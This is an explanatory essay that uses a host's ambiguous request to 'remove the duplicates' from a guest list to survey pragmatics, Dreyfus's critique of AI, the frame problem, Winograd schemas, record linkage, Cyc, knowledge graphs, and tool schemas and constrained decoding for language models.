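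Suppose the three objects are equally likely, every word has zero cost and α is 1. A literal listener who hears "blue" rules out the green square and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other two. "Circle" would have identified the blue circle for certain.

With these settings the speaker's formula reduces to L₀, so the speaker says each word with probability proportional to the chance that a literal listener who hears it picks the right object. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give a chance of 1/2, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. For the blue circle, "blue" gives 1/2 and "circle" gives 1, so the speaker says "blue" one time in three.

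The pragmatic listener works backwards from this. A speaker would say "blue" with probability 1/2 when referring to the square and 1/3 when referring to the circle. Dividing each probability by their sum, 5/6, gives 0.6 for the blue square and 0.4 for the blue circle.

| On hearing "blue" | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal listener's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
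| Chance that a speaker would say "blue" for this object | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The reasoning is Grice's: a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". But the inference is weak at these settings, reducing the listener's uncertainty only from 1 bit to about 0.97. If α is 4, so that the speaker nearly always picks the most useful word, the probability of the blue square rises to about 0.89. The answer also depends on which objects the listener expects to come up. If the circle is twice as likely as either of the other objects, and we follow Frank and Goodman in leaving such expectations out of the literal listener, the probability of the blue square at the original α drops to 0.43 and the circle becomes the better guess.

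Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people online to place bets. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and another on which object a speaker meant by a word. A third group was told only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and the researchers used this group's bets to measure P(*o*). The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and 0.99 with the second group's. The second correlation fell to 0.87 without the cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100.

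Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) were less impressed in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, finding that reasoning leads to a single object in only about 17 per cent of the original items. In many others, the word fitted only one object or reasoning could not help. In their three experiments, a literal listener combined with the measured expectations predicted people's choices as well as the full model did. They also discuss a replication by other researchers that used a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. Given the word "green", 64 per cent of listeners chose the green circle, as the model predicts. Given "circle", 65 per cent chose the blue circle. The model does not favor that choice on reasoning alone, but most people had already thought the blue circle was the most likely topic.

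So speakers in these brief games choose informative words, but listeners seldom think about why the speaker chose them. Sikos and colleagues accept that such games give people little reason to do so. The model has done better elsewhere. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review extensions that deal with exaggeration, irony and vague words. They also use the approach to explain why "some of the students passed" suggests that not all did, since a speaker who knew that all had passed would have said "all". Listeners also adjust to the speaker, taking an ambiguous message more literally when they think a child sent it.

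This kind of analysis first requires someone to list the objects, the words, which objects each word is true of, and how likely each object is. That is easy for three shapes on a screen. For a host's request to "remove the duplicates", the list would have to include the host's possible intentions, the other requests the host might have made, and the odds of each. People get all of that from what they know about hosts and parties.

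### What the words take for granted

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, used a short story to show how much a translator has to know. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be something to write with or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator may need a different word for each. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and small enough for a playpen, though the story doesn't mention sizes. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make this choice, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

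A program might look for clues in nearby words such as "toy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus changed the story so that this would not work. In his version, which appears in *Speaking the language of the computer* (Dreyfus, 1998), John sits beside his pen, draws a picture with a red pen and then finds his toy box inside the pen. The last "pen" now has words near it that suggest each meaning, so only knowledge about boxes and pens can show which one is meant.

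The AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed giving machines enough common-sense geometry and physics to interpret ambiguous sentences such as "the box is in the pen". Bar-Hillel thought a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", since the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) considers this argument too quick, because a machine can derive endless facts from a limited stock. For example, the sizes of 100 objects are enough to settle 4,950 comparisons between pairs. Dreyfus's own objection was that the significance of facts about size depends on the situation. Whispered in a James Bond film, "the box is in the pen" might well mean that something tiny is inside a fountain pen rather than a playpen. In 1984, the Cyc project set out to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

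The guest list depends on unstated facts too. Rows 1 and 2 may be two women named Maria Lopez or one woman with two email addresses. Jon and John Smith, who share an email address, may be a father and son or one guest whose name was misspelled. People know that these things happen, but that knowledge isn't in the file. A helper who thinks only of spelling mistakes will merge the Smiths, while one who also remembers that some families share an email account may ask the host first.

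### What stays the same and what might go wrong

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted programs to reason with facts written as sentences in a formal language. He based his theory on "situations". A situation is the complete state of affairs at an instant, and an action leads from one situation to the next. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this approach, which they called the frame problem.

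In the first situation, row 3 contains the address jon@c.example. The host deletes row 6, which produces a second situation. We assume that row 3 is unchanged, but in logic nothing follows about row 3 in the second situation unless a statement connects the two situations. With 20 possible actions and 50 facts, there are 1,000 pairs of an action and a fact, and each pair in which the action doesn't change the fact needs its own statement. If every action changes two facts, that requires 960 statements.

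Ordinary programs rarely run into this, because a memory location keeps its contents until an instruction changes them. Designers of planning programs adopted the same convention in the early 1970s. Logicians took longer to find an equivalent. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that, under certain assumptions, one statement per fact is enough, which reduces the 1,000 statements to 50. The statement for each fact is that it is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true before and the action didn't make it false.

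The convention works for facts that an action changes directly, but it doesn't help with the action's effects elsewhere. When the host deletes John Smith from the file, the other rows stay correct, but the seating plan and the number of meals ordered last week may now be wrong. Philosophers often use "frame problem" for the wider question of how anyone knows which beliefs to reconsider without going through them all. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that had to pull a wagon out of a room containing a bomb. The bomb went off just after the robot finished proving that moving the wagon wouldn't change the color of the walls.

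McCarthy's qualification problem concerns the conditions under which a rule holds. Turning the key starts a car, unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or, in his example, someone has put a potato in the tailpipe. Nobody can list every exception, and drivers don't check for the unlikely ones. Even the simplest rule for the guest list has exceptions. Rows 5 and 6 match exactly, but the two entries for Ana Ruiz might be a mother and daughter who share a name and an email account. The problem closely resembles Waismann's point that no definition covers every case, but it concerns rules of thumb rather than definitions.

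McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that nothing unusual is going on unless it has information to the contrary, as people appear to do. But such assumptions can conflict, as with the Smiths. A shared email address normally means one person, while different names normally mean different people. A program needs a further reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

### Dreyfus's regress

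Dreyfus thought that such difficulties would never end, because they came from the way researchers were trying to build intelligent machines. He had already warned of an infinite regress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. The fuller argument in his 1972 book comes down to this:

1. What a sentence means depends on its context.
2. A computer can take account of a context only if someone states it as explicit facts, with explicit rules for using them.
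3. Choosing and applying those facts and rules depends on a further context.
4. So the computer needs a context for its context, then another for that one, and the process never ends.

It is hard to dispute that people use context to understand sentences. Dreyfus borrows an example from the linguists Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor. In a conversation about intellectual history, "He follows Marx" means that he is a disciple of Karl Marx, not that he is trailing Groucho. Context even helps people understand sentences that seem to break the rules. "The idea is in the pen" makes sense to people discussing promising authors, although ideas have no size and can't be inside anything.

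The second premise described how AI researchers worked at the time. McCarthy, for instance, wrote "I am at home" as a formula that holds in certain situations, and Dreyfus used this example to show what such a formula misses. You can be at home while in the backyard, and you may not be at home inside a house you own if you haven't moved in yet.

Dreyfus defends the third premise by asking how a machine would recognize what kind of occasion it was dealing with. The number of people present, the temperature and the day of the week might each matter. At a party, people's clothes usually matter and the shape of the clouds doesn't, but you can only know this if you know that it is a party. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote programs that conversed in plain language, proposed a tree of contexts with a shared culture at the top, so that the program could work downwards. Dreyfus replied that the same problem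 arises at the top, because no list of features identifies human life as such. People never have to recognize it, since they are already living it.

Dreyfus supports the premise with an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein about rules. If every sensible action follows a rule, then applying the rule is also an action and needs another rule, and so on without end. People do understand one another, so Dreyfus concludes that they don't do it by applying rules to facts.

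The third premise assumes more than it seems to. The regress would stop if some facts had the same relevance and significance in every context, and Dreyfus argues against this mainly by noting that nobody had found any. The regress can also stop in practice when a program is given its context in advance. Weizenbaum thought researchers could build useful programs by supplying a broad context this way, and a program that only handles guest lists doesn't have to work out that it is dealing with a guest list. The argument is most effective against a machine that is supposed to follow any request.

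Systems that learn from examples cast doubt on the second premise. Nobody gives a language model a table of the sizes of boxes and pens, or a rule for recognizing spy films. What comes next in a text depends on context, so a model trained to predict text comes to reflect context. The only rules it follows exactly are those of arithmetic, which need no further context because they work the same way whether the text is about a farm or a spy.

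Dreyfus's own distinctions make it hard to defend him by saying that explicit rules are still at work one level down. He accepted that a computer could in principle reproduce a nervous system's behavior by solving the equations of physics, but denied that this would mean handling information by rules in the sense AI researchers intended. By the same standard, a rule for multiplying numbers doesn't count as a rule about pens.

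The better replies concern learning. In 1972, Dreyfus conceded that giving a machine a baby's reflexes and letting it learn "might be a way out", but added that no one in AI was then trying this and that it would not solve the puzzle. If the learner can already tell which features matter, we have assumed what we wanted to explain. If it has only fixed responses, we don't know how it ever becomes flexible. This is still a reasonable complaint about how little anyone can explain of what happens in training, but it is a weaker argument that a machine can't learn to be flexible.

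Dreyfus's later essay suggests another reply. By 1998 he held that people's shared background is a collection of social skills rather than a set of beliefs, even unspoken ones, and that writing it out as facts was "a task one cannot even begin". A language model learns mostly from what people have written, and people seldom write down what goes without saying. For example, people probably write about families sharing an email account mainly when the arrangement has caused trouble. If so, a model's knowledge could be weakest on the things speakers most often leave unsaid.

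In the same essay he doubted that computers using the techniques of the day would ever come close to ordinary conversation, and concluded that people would need an artificial language to exchange information with them. Language models use different techniques, so they don't strictly refute him, but they do now hold the kind of conversation he doubted computers could have. This doesn't show that they also have the background knowledge, which researchers had already designed a test for.

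### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU could discuss a tabletop of toy blocks and who, as Dreyfus reports, later lost faith in AI. Each question comes as a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If we change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

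Levesque meant the challenge as an alternative to Turing's imitation game, in which a program can do well by joking and evading questions. In the challenge, every question has a right answer that people find obvious. Grammar doesn't help, because "it" could refer to either object. Changing a single word was supposed to defeat programs that rely on which words often occur together. As with Bar-Hillel's box, the reader seems to need to know how things fit inside other things. At the first competition, in 2016, the best program answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly.

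Language models first made progress on ambiguous pronouns with a simple method. Given a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is the wrong size, the program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chooses the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. In 2018 this method scored about 64 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences. Extra training on similar questions brought a bigger improvement. In 2019 researchers released WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 such problems written by online workers, and a model trained on it scored 90 per cent on the original set.

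In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues accept that programs have beaten the test, but doubt that this settled whether machines have common sense. Davis and co-author Leora Morgenstern had helped Levesque develop the challenge. Its designers had expected that only a program with common-sense knowledge could do well. Instead, systems succeeded after training on tens of thousands of similar problems, while still making elementary mistakes in other tasks.

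Some of the original sentences were also easier than intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs and remove trees, so the word "repaired" is almost enough to identify "it" as the roof. Earlier researchers had found this weakness in about 13.5 per cent of the sentences. That is too few to explain a score of 90 per cent, so the models must have learned a good deal more than word associations, though the score doesn't show the full extent of what they learned.

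Rewording test questions is one way to check how robust a model's performance is. In *WinoWhat* (2025), Ine Gevers and colleagues paraphrased WinoGrande's validation questions, and every model they tested did worse on the paraphrases. They searched the models' training data for the questions and found that memorization had very little effect, so the drop probably has another cause. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) applied seven kinds of variation to a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and found that the 41 models it evaluated were far from robust.

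A paraphrase shouldn't confuse a person who knows how trophies fit into suitcases, so these results are evidence against the idea that the models had this knowledge in a form they could use anywhere. The results are weaker evidence about current systems, because the models in both studies date from early 2025 or before.

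## Organising data so that machines can use it

Programs need less of people's background knowledge if someone records the facts in a form that leaves little to interpret. The most common form is the database table. In the 1960s, databases arranged their records in rigid hierarchies, according to IBM's *The relational database*, and specialists often had to write a whole program to look up one fact. Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed treating data as mathematical relations instead in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970). A relation is a set of rows, each with one value for every column, and neither the order of the rows nor where they are stored matters. A user can ask for the email address in the row where the name is Ana Ruiz, and the software works out where to find it. Codd wanted programs to keep working when the data grew or when engineers changed how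 the machine stored it.

### Tables and keys

A schema specifies which fields a dataset has, what type each field has and which fields must have unique values. The host's schema might have text columns for names and email addresses and a date column for the day each reply arrived. The software would then reject "soon" as a date. A date column also avoids the problem Excel's command has with one date typed in two ways, because it stores the same value for both. When the data is entered, someone still has to decide whether 3/8 means 8 March or 3 August.

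A mathematical set can't contain the same member twice, so one of Codd's relations couldn't hold both of Ana Ruiz's rows. But commercial databases accept identical rows unless the schema includes a key, which is a column or combination of columns whose value must differ in every row.

If the host makes the email address the key, the database accepts rows 1, 2, 3 and 5. It rejects row 4, because jon@c.example is already there, and it also rejects row 6. The result is the same as if a program had removed duplicates by email and kept the first copy. Choosing a key therefore selects one of the eight readings of the host's request and applies it to every later reply as well. If John Smith is Jon's father and shares his email address, he can't be added to the list until he has an address of his own.

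Database designers usually avoid this by inventing a key that has no other meaning, such as a guest number. One table has a row for each guest, and a second table lists email addresses, each with the number of the guest who uses it. Maria Lopez can have two addresses and the Smiths can share one. "Duplicate" now has an exact meaning, which is two entries with the same guest number.

But guests don't send in their numbers. If the software gives each reply the next number in sequence, the six rows get six different numbers, so none of them count as duplicates. Someone has to decide that two rows refer to the same guest before they can be given the same number.

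### Deciding which rows are the same guest

Statisticians call this decision record linkage. It comes up when an office has to combine lists that don't share an ID number, such as a census and a register of births. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who worked at Canada's national statistics office, published the method that most later systems follow. The UK government's free linkage software also uses their method, according to Data in Government's *Splink* (2022).

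The method needs two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person. It is less than 1 because people make typing mistakes and change their addresses. The second, *u*, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, who may share a name by chance. If the field agrees, the pair of records scores log₂(*m*/*u*). If it disagrees, the pair scores log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative.

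Suppose that *m* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.01 for names, and that *m* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.001 for email addresses.

| Field | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | log₂(0.9/0.01) = 6.49 | log₂(0.1/0.99) = −3.31 |
| Email | log₂(0.8/0.001) = 9.64 | log₂(0.2/0.999) = −2.32 |

A matching email address counts for more than a matching name because strangers hardly ever share an email address. Splink's designers likewise say that a matching date of birth is better evidence than a matching gender. Adding the weights for each field gives each pair of records a score.

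| Pair | Name | Email | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Marias (rows 1 and 2) | 6.49 | −2.32 | 4.2 |
| The Smiths (rows 3 and 4) | −3.31 | 9.64 | 6.3 |
| The Anas (rows 5 and 6) | 6.49 | 9.64 | 16.1 |

Every other pair disagrees on both fields and scores −5.6. Each point doubles the odds that the two rows describe the same person. The program merges every pair that scores above some threshold. A threshold of 5 merges the Smiths but not the Marias, and a threshold of 3 merges both. Either threshold merges the Anas into one guest.

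The threshold depends on what the list is for, so the six rows alone can't determine it. If the host is sending invitations, a wrong merge leaves somebody without one, while a missed merge costs an extra stamp, so the threshold should be high. If the host is running a raffle with one ticket per person, a missed merge lets someone enter twice, so a lower threshold makes more sense, even though the arithmetic is the same.

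Fellegi and Sunter also allowed for doubt by using two thresholds, with a person checking the pairs in between. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide* describes software that similarly sorts pairs into matches, non-matches and "unsure". With thresholds of 3 and 10, the program would merge the Anas and ask the host about the Marias and the Smiths. This can save a lot of work. According to slides in *Record Linkage*, from the Basque statistics office Eustat, matching by hand took 3,000 clerks six months, with 5 per cent false matches. In a partly automated version from 1990, the computer matched 75 per cent of the records and 200 clerks finished the rest in six weeks, with 0.2 per cent false matches.

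The scores are easy to misread as probabilities. Health Samurai's *Mathematical details*, the documentation for a commercial product, warns that a score has to be combined with the odds of a match before the records are compared. Six rows make 15 pairs. If the host expects one of them to be a true duplicate, the odds start at 1 to 14, and the Smiths' score raises the probability that they are the same man to about 85 per cent. A list of 1,000 rows makes 499,500 pairs. If 50 of those are true duplicates, the same score gives the Smiths a probability of less than 1 per cent. A threshold of 5 would also merge about 500 pairs of strangers, since one pair in a thousand agrees on email by chance under the assumed value of *u*.

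When we add the weights, we also assume that once we know whether two records belong to the same person, agreement on one field doesn't change the chance of agreement on another. This fails for families, because relatives who share an email account are far more likely than strangers to share a name. The total of 16.1 therefore overstates the evidence that the two Anas are one woman. If they are mother and daughter, it would be wrong to merge them, even though their merge looks the most certain on the list.

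### Statements that programs can combine

A guest number identifies a guest only within the host's own database, and the caterer's database may use the same number for somebody else. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, promoted the Semantic Web from around 2000 as a way to solve this problem for the whole internet. Each thing gets an identifier that looks like a web address and refers to the same thing everywhere. Publishers write their facts as statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Ana Ruiz – is attending – the wedding". Anyone can then combine statements from different sites that use the same identifier.

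An ontology is a machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. It might include the rule that every guest is a person, so that a program that reads "Ana Ruiz is a guest" can infer that she is a person. OWL, the Semantic Web's language for ontologies, can also describe relations. For example, Friend of a Friend, an early vocabulary, specifies that a personal mailbox belongs to only one owner. If two entries on the guest list have the same personal mailbox, a program can infer that they refer to the same person.

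| Source | Subject | Predicate | Object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 3 | Jon Smith | has mailbox | jon@c.example |
| Row 4 | John Smith | has mailbox | jon@c.example |
| Ontology | has mailbox | is | a relation that allows each mailbox one owner |
| Inference | Jon Smith | is the same as | John Smith |

A database with email as its key would reject row 4. A reasoning program using the ontology accepts both rows and infers that they describe one man, because OWL doesn't assume that two names belong to two things. Everything known about Jon now applies to John, so if Jon is a vegetarian, the caterer's program will give John the vegetarian meal too. The reasoning is valid, so if the Smiths are father and son, the fault is in the ontology, whose author assumed that relatives don't share mailboxes. Unlike record linkage, this inference leaves no doubt about whether the Smiths are one man.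 Adding a statement that Jon and John are different people would produce a contradiction. The program can detect it but can't determine which statement is wrong.

In *Metacrap*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2001) thought the plan was hopeless. He imagines washing-machine makers agreeing on a common vocabulary for size, capacity, energy and water use, and price, and publishing their catalogs in it. He gives seven reasons why such schemes fail: the people who fill in the data lie, are lazy, are stupid and don't know themselves; schemas aren't neutral; metrics influence results; and there is more than one way to describe something.

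The objections about schemas are the hardest to address. Suppose the washing-machine vocabulary has a field for energy use and none for noise. A quiet machine then looks the same as a loud one, and a manufacturer that wants to sell more will reduce the energy figure instead of the noise. Careful data entry doesn't help, because whoever wrote the schema had already left noise out. Similarly, the host who used email addresses as a key had no way to distinguish family members who shared one account.

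The objections about people depend more on who enters the data and why. D'Arcy Norman (2004), in a post also called *Metacrap*, thought Doctorow's points were valid for descriptions that ordinary users type in, though a bit overgeneralized. Doctorow thought metadata was useful for rough assumptions and preferred the kind people create without meaning to, such as the links Google counted to judge a page's reputation. The web of shared statements never became widespread, but a modest version did. Since 2011 search engines have encouraged sites to label prices, opening hours and review scores with the Schema.org vocabulary so that they can show them in search results. This gives shops a reason to fill in the labels, but also to exaggerate the scores.

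### Cyc

The Semantic Web mostly recorded facts that people publish, while the Cyc project, started by Douglas Lenat, tried to record the knowledge that nobody publishes because everybody has it. The project's fullest recent defense is *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models.

Cyc's staff looked through random pieces of text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In one sentence, someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. If we change "head" to "roof", "its" refers to the barn instead of the horse, much as in a Winograd schema. So a member of staff wrote down that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then made each statement as general as they could while keeping it usually true, giving "animals have heads" and "anything with a head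 has only one". The staff could state exceptions, such as hydras, separately.

Generalizing greatly reduced the number of rules that Cyc's staff had to write. A program covering the 10,000 most common kinds of living things would need roughly a hundred million rules to record that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is an oak, and so on. The staff instead gave Cyc biologists' classification of species and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Even so, writing Cyc's tens of millions of assertions took about 2,000 person-years over four decades.

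Cyc draws inferences by combining such statements. Lenat and Marcus ask whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc would reason that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant achievement, that such an achievement by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. It can print every step and the source of each rule. The answer is very likely but not certain, because the rules have exceptions.

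Dreyfus had argued that facts are useless without a context to interpret them in, and the project responded by writing down the contexts as well. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, which its staff call microtheories. It can list several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context, but answers that there are none in the real-world context. Contexts inherit from broader ones, so the one for Canadian professional hockey includes whatever is true of Canadian sports. When a new statement contradicted an old one, the software flagged the conflict, and the staff could often keep both statements by assigning them to different contexts, such as different years.

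Cyc can also choose between conflicting default assumptions, a problem McCarthy's approach left open. It collects the arguments for and against each answer and usually prefers the more specific arguments. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, it concludes that Fred from Vitoria speaks Basque. This method wouldn't settle the case of the Smiths, because the assumption about shared addresses is no more specific than the one about different names.

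Lenat and Marcus's main argument for Cyc is that it can explain and check its conclusions, which language models can't do reliably. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc started from statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious, and looked for a chain of causes to explain each one. Some chains predicted other facts about the patient, such as a raised vitamin D level, which researchers could then look up. Lenat and Marcus also argue that a language model can't learn from text what nobody bothers to write, such as the fact that people believe cats can breathe. They report that ChatGPT couldn't tell them whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*, though that was a 2023 model and examples like this have dated quickly.

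They also concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it understands ordinary language less well than a chatbot, and that it is often too slow. Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs because its general one was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. The team had quietly switched off the general program about ten years earlier.

The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called Cyc a catastrophic failure because people must endlessly add knowledge by hand and it can't learn for itself. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1991 that a statement's meaning depends on how people use it, which adding more statements can't supply. The results are hard to judge from outside, because Lenat and Marcus describe successes but give no scores on tests that other systems have taken, and Lenat was defending his life's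 work. Cyc did show that people can write down far more common sense than Dreyfus expected, and that machines can reason with it. But nobody has shown that Cyc ever had close to enough for ordinary conversation, which language models managed first by a different method.

### Knowledge graphs

Unlike Cyc, large knowledge graphs record many simple facts and involve little reasoning. Google introduced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, opened the same year and now describes more than 100 million things. Wikipedia's language editions, search engines and voice assistants all draw on it.

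Wikidata's most useful feature is probably its numbering, which identifies well-known people, places and works as the guest number identifies guests. The two football players called Clay Matthews have different identifiers, which are the same in every language. Many entries also list the numbers that libraries and film databases use for the same thing, so other organizations can link their records without estimating *m* and *u*.

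It also addresses some of Doctorow's complaints by allowing conflicting claims. If sources disagree about a birth date, editors can record both dates with a reference for each and mark one as preferred. Rules about what an entry should contain produce warnings, but editors can still save an entry that breaks them.

Because they are simple, statements of the form subject, predicate, object can't easily express the difference between "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother", an example from Lenat and Marcus. All Swedes have the same king but not the same mother. Logic can express this through the order in which a statement introduces the king and the Swede, and Cyc's language can do this too. Lenat and Marcus call the simpler notations "baby-talk", but those notations are fast and volunteers can use them.

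Even a perfect knowledge graph doesn't settle what the user meant. If someone asks how many sacks Clay Matthews had, a program can use the graph to find that two players share that name, but not to tell which one the user meant. Wikidata also has no entries for the host's guests unless they are famous.

### Schemas for language models

Although language models can read untidy text, developers now use more schemas, because a model that acts on the world has to pass its decisions to ordinary programs. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for this. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model can decide for itself when to use a tool, and each tool has a unique name, a description in plain words, a schema and, optionally, a second schema for the result. Developers write these schemas in JSON Schema, a notation based on JSON, which is a text format for labeled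 values. Since July 2026, the protocol has accepted any feature of the current version of JSON Schema.

A tool for the guest list could have the following inputs.

| Field | Allowed values | Required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| match_on | row, name, email, name_or_email | Yes |
| keep | one, none | Yes |

The four values of one field and the two of the other give eight possible calls, one for each reading of "remove the duplicates". To match on email and keep one copy, the model writes `{"match_on": "email", "keep": "one"}`, and an ordinary program carries out the call. The schema makes the choice explicit and requires the model to make it, but doesn't indicate which choice the host would want.

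Models don't always follow a format when asked, so AI companies also enforce it. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the model is filling in match_on and gives "email" a probability of 0.5, "household" 0.3 and "name" 0.2. "Household" isn't an allowed value, so its probability becomes zero. Dividing the other two by their total, 0.7, gives 0.71 for "email" and 0.29 for "name". OpenAI introduced this in 2024, together with extra training on complicated schemas. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that, with both, a new model matched the schema in 100 per cent of OpenAI's own tests, against less than 40 per cent for an earlier model.

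Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcement can't make the answer worse if the model has done the same reasoning beforehand, the prompt and required format are the same, and the schema allows the correct answer. This follows from the division, because dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't lower the correct answer's probability. If "email" is right, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.71. But if the host wanted one invitation per household, enforcement has removed the right answer, and every call the model can make is wrong.

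### What strict formats improve and what they harm

*ExtractBench* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of JSON Schema, and that none of the output was valid for a 369-field schema designed for company financial reports. For ordinary schemas, though, producing output with the right structure is nearly a solved problem.

Models are better at producing valid structured output than at filling it with correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and checked every value in the reply. Overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON that fitted the schema 99.3 per cent of the time, but only 79.8 per cent of its values were correct, and it got an entire record right 46.9 per cent of the time. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0 per cent of values right on encyclopedia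 text, 67.2 per cent on scanned documents and 23.7 per cent on recorded meetings. The models read transcripts of the scans and recordings, so errors in processing images or audio don't explain the drop, but the meetings were much longer. A model got no credit for writing "United States" where the answer was "American", or for giving a correct list in the wrong order. Most models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. One of the ranked models, which came sixth, appears to belong to the researchers' own company.

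Requiring a format can also make a model worse at the task itself. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other formats on mathematics, science and logic problems. All six models with openly available weights did worse on average when they had to use a format. Asking for the format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. Letting a model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

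The loss in accuracy from using JSON seems to depend on how hard the problem is for the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on about 100 of the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent with or without JSON. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent with JSON, largely because its answers hit the length limit before they were finished. Lee and colleagues had found no such loss for Haiku. The two results are compatible because Fan's problems were harder and the schema unusually demanding, with separate fields for the approach, the known values and the checking of each step.

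In Fan's most extreme case, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 60 to 10 per cent when it had to submit its answer through a tool call. The model filled in the fields without first working out the answer. When the tool was optional, the model hardly ever used it and scored 57 per cent. The paper has a single author and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, but the result shows how much the interface can affect accuracy.

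Researchers still disagree about whether accuracy falls because a format is requested or because it is enforced. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when everything else stayed the same. In a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, enforcing an answer of exactly four letters helped more than enforcing JSON, since the four-letter rule gave the software information about the answer. But models could still do worse when reasoning inside a JSON field than when reasoning freely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse pattern in three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 25.3 points, with by far the largest loss for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the difference may arise because enforcement that begins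 with the first word can change how a model reasons, a possibility excluded by the proof's assumptions.

The evidence on tool calls is thinner but agrees with the work on values. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) described the same tools to a model either in prose or in JSON Schema. With schemas, the model made fewer badly formed calls but just as many inappropriate ones. This was a pilot with one tiny model that completed none of its tasks, so it shows little about the systems people use. *Agent Seer* (2026) reports that tools with more parameters were associated with worse calls in its sample.

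A tool's schema still contains ordinary words. *match_on* and *name* are exact strings, but a model has to guess whether "name" covers surnames alone or whether "Jon" and "John" count as the same. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) treats tool definitions as instructions to the model, and lists ambiguous names and overlapping tools among the causes of wrong calls. Developers can add a longer description, but that is also in plain language. They could also add the value "household", or one for "the host hasn't said", if they think of it. Otherwise the model must choose one of the eight calls. If it matches on email and keeps one copy, the call is valid, and the program deletes John Smith even if he is Jon's father.

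## Exact languages for stating what is wanted

A tool schema lets a model choose among exact requests that a developer wrote in advance. A more ambitious approach gives people a language for stating any request exactly. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz hoped for a notation so exact that people could settle arguments, including legal ones, by calculating.

### Dijkstra and Minsky

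In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1978) argues that instructing machines in English or Dutch would make programming harder. Many people have hoped for such machines because they blame formal notation for the difficulty of programming. But a machine that does more of the work doesn't necessarily leave less for its user, Dijkstra argues, because the two also have to communicate, and a change in how they communicate can mean more work for both.

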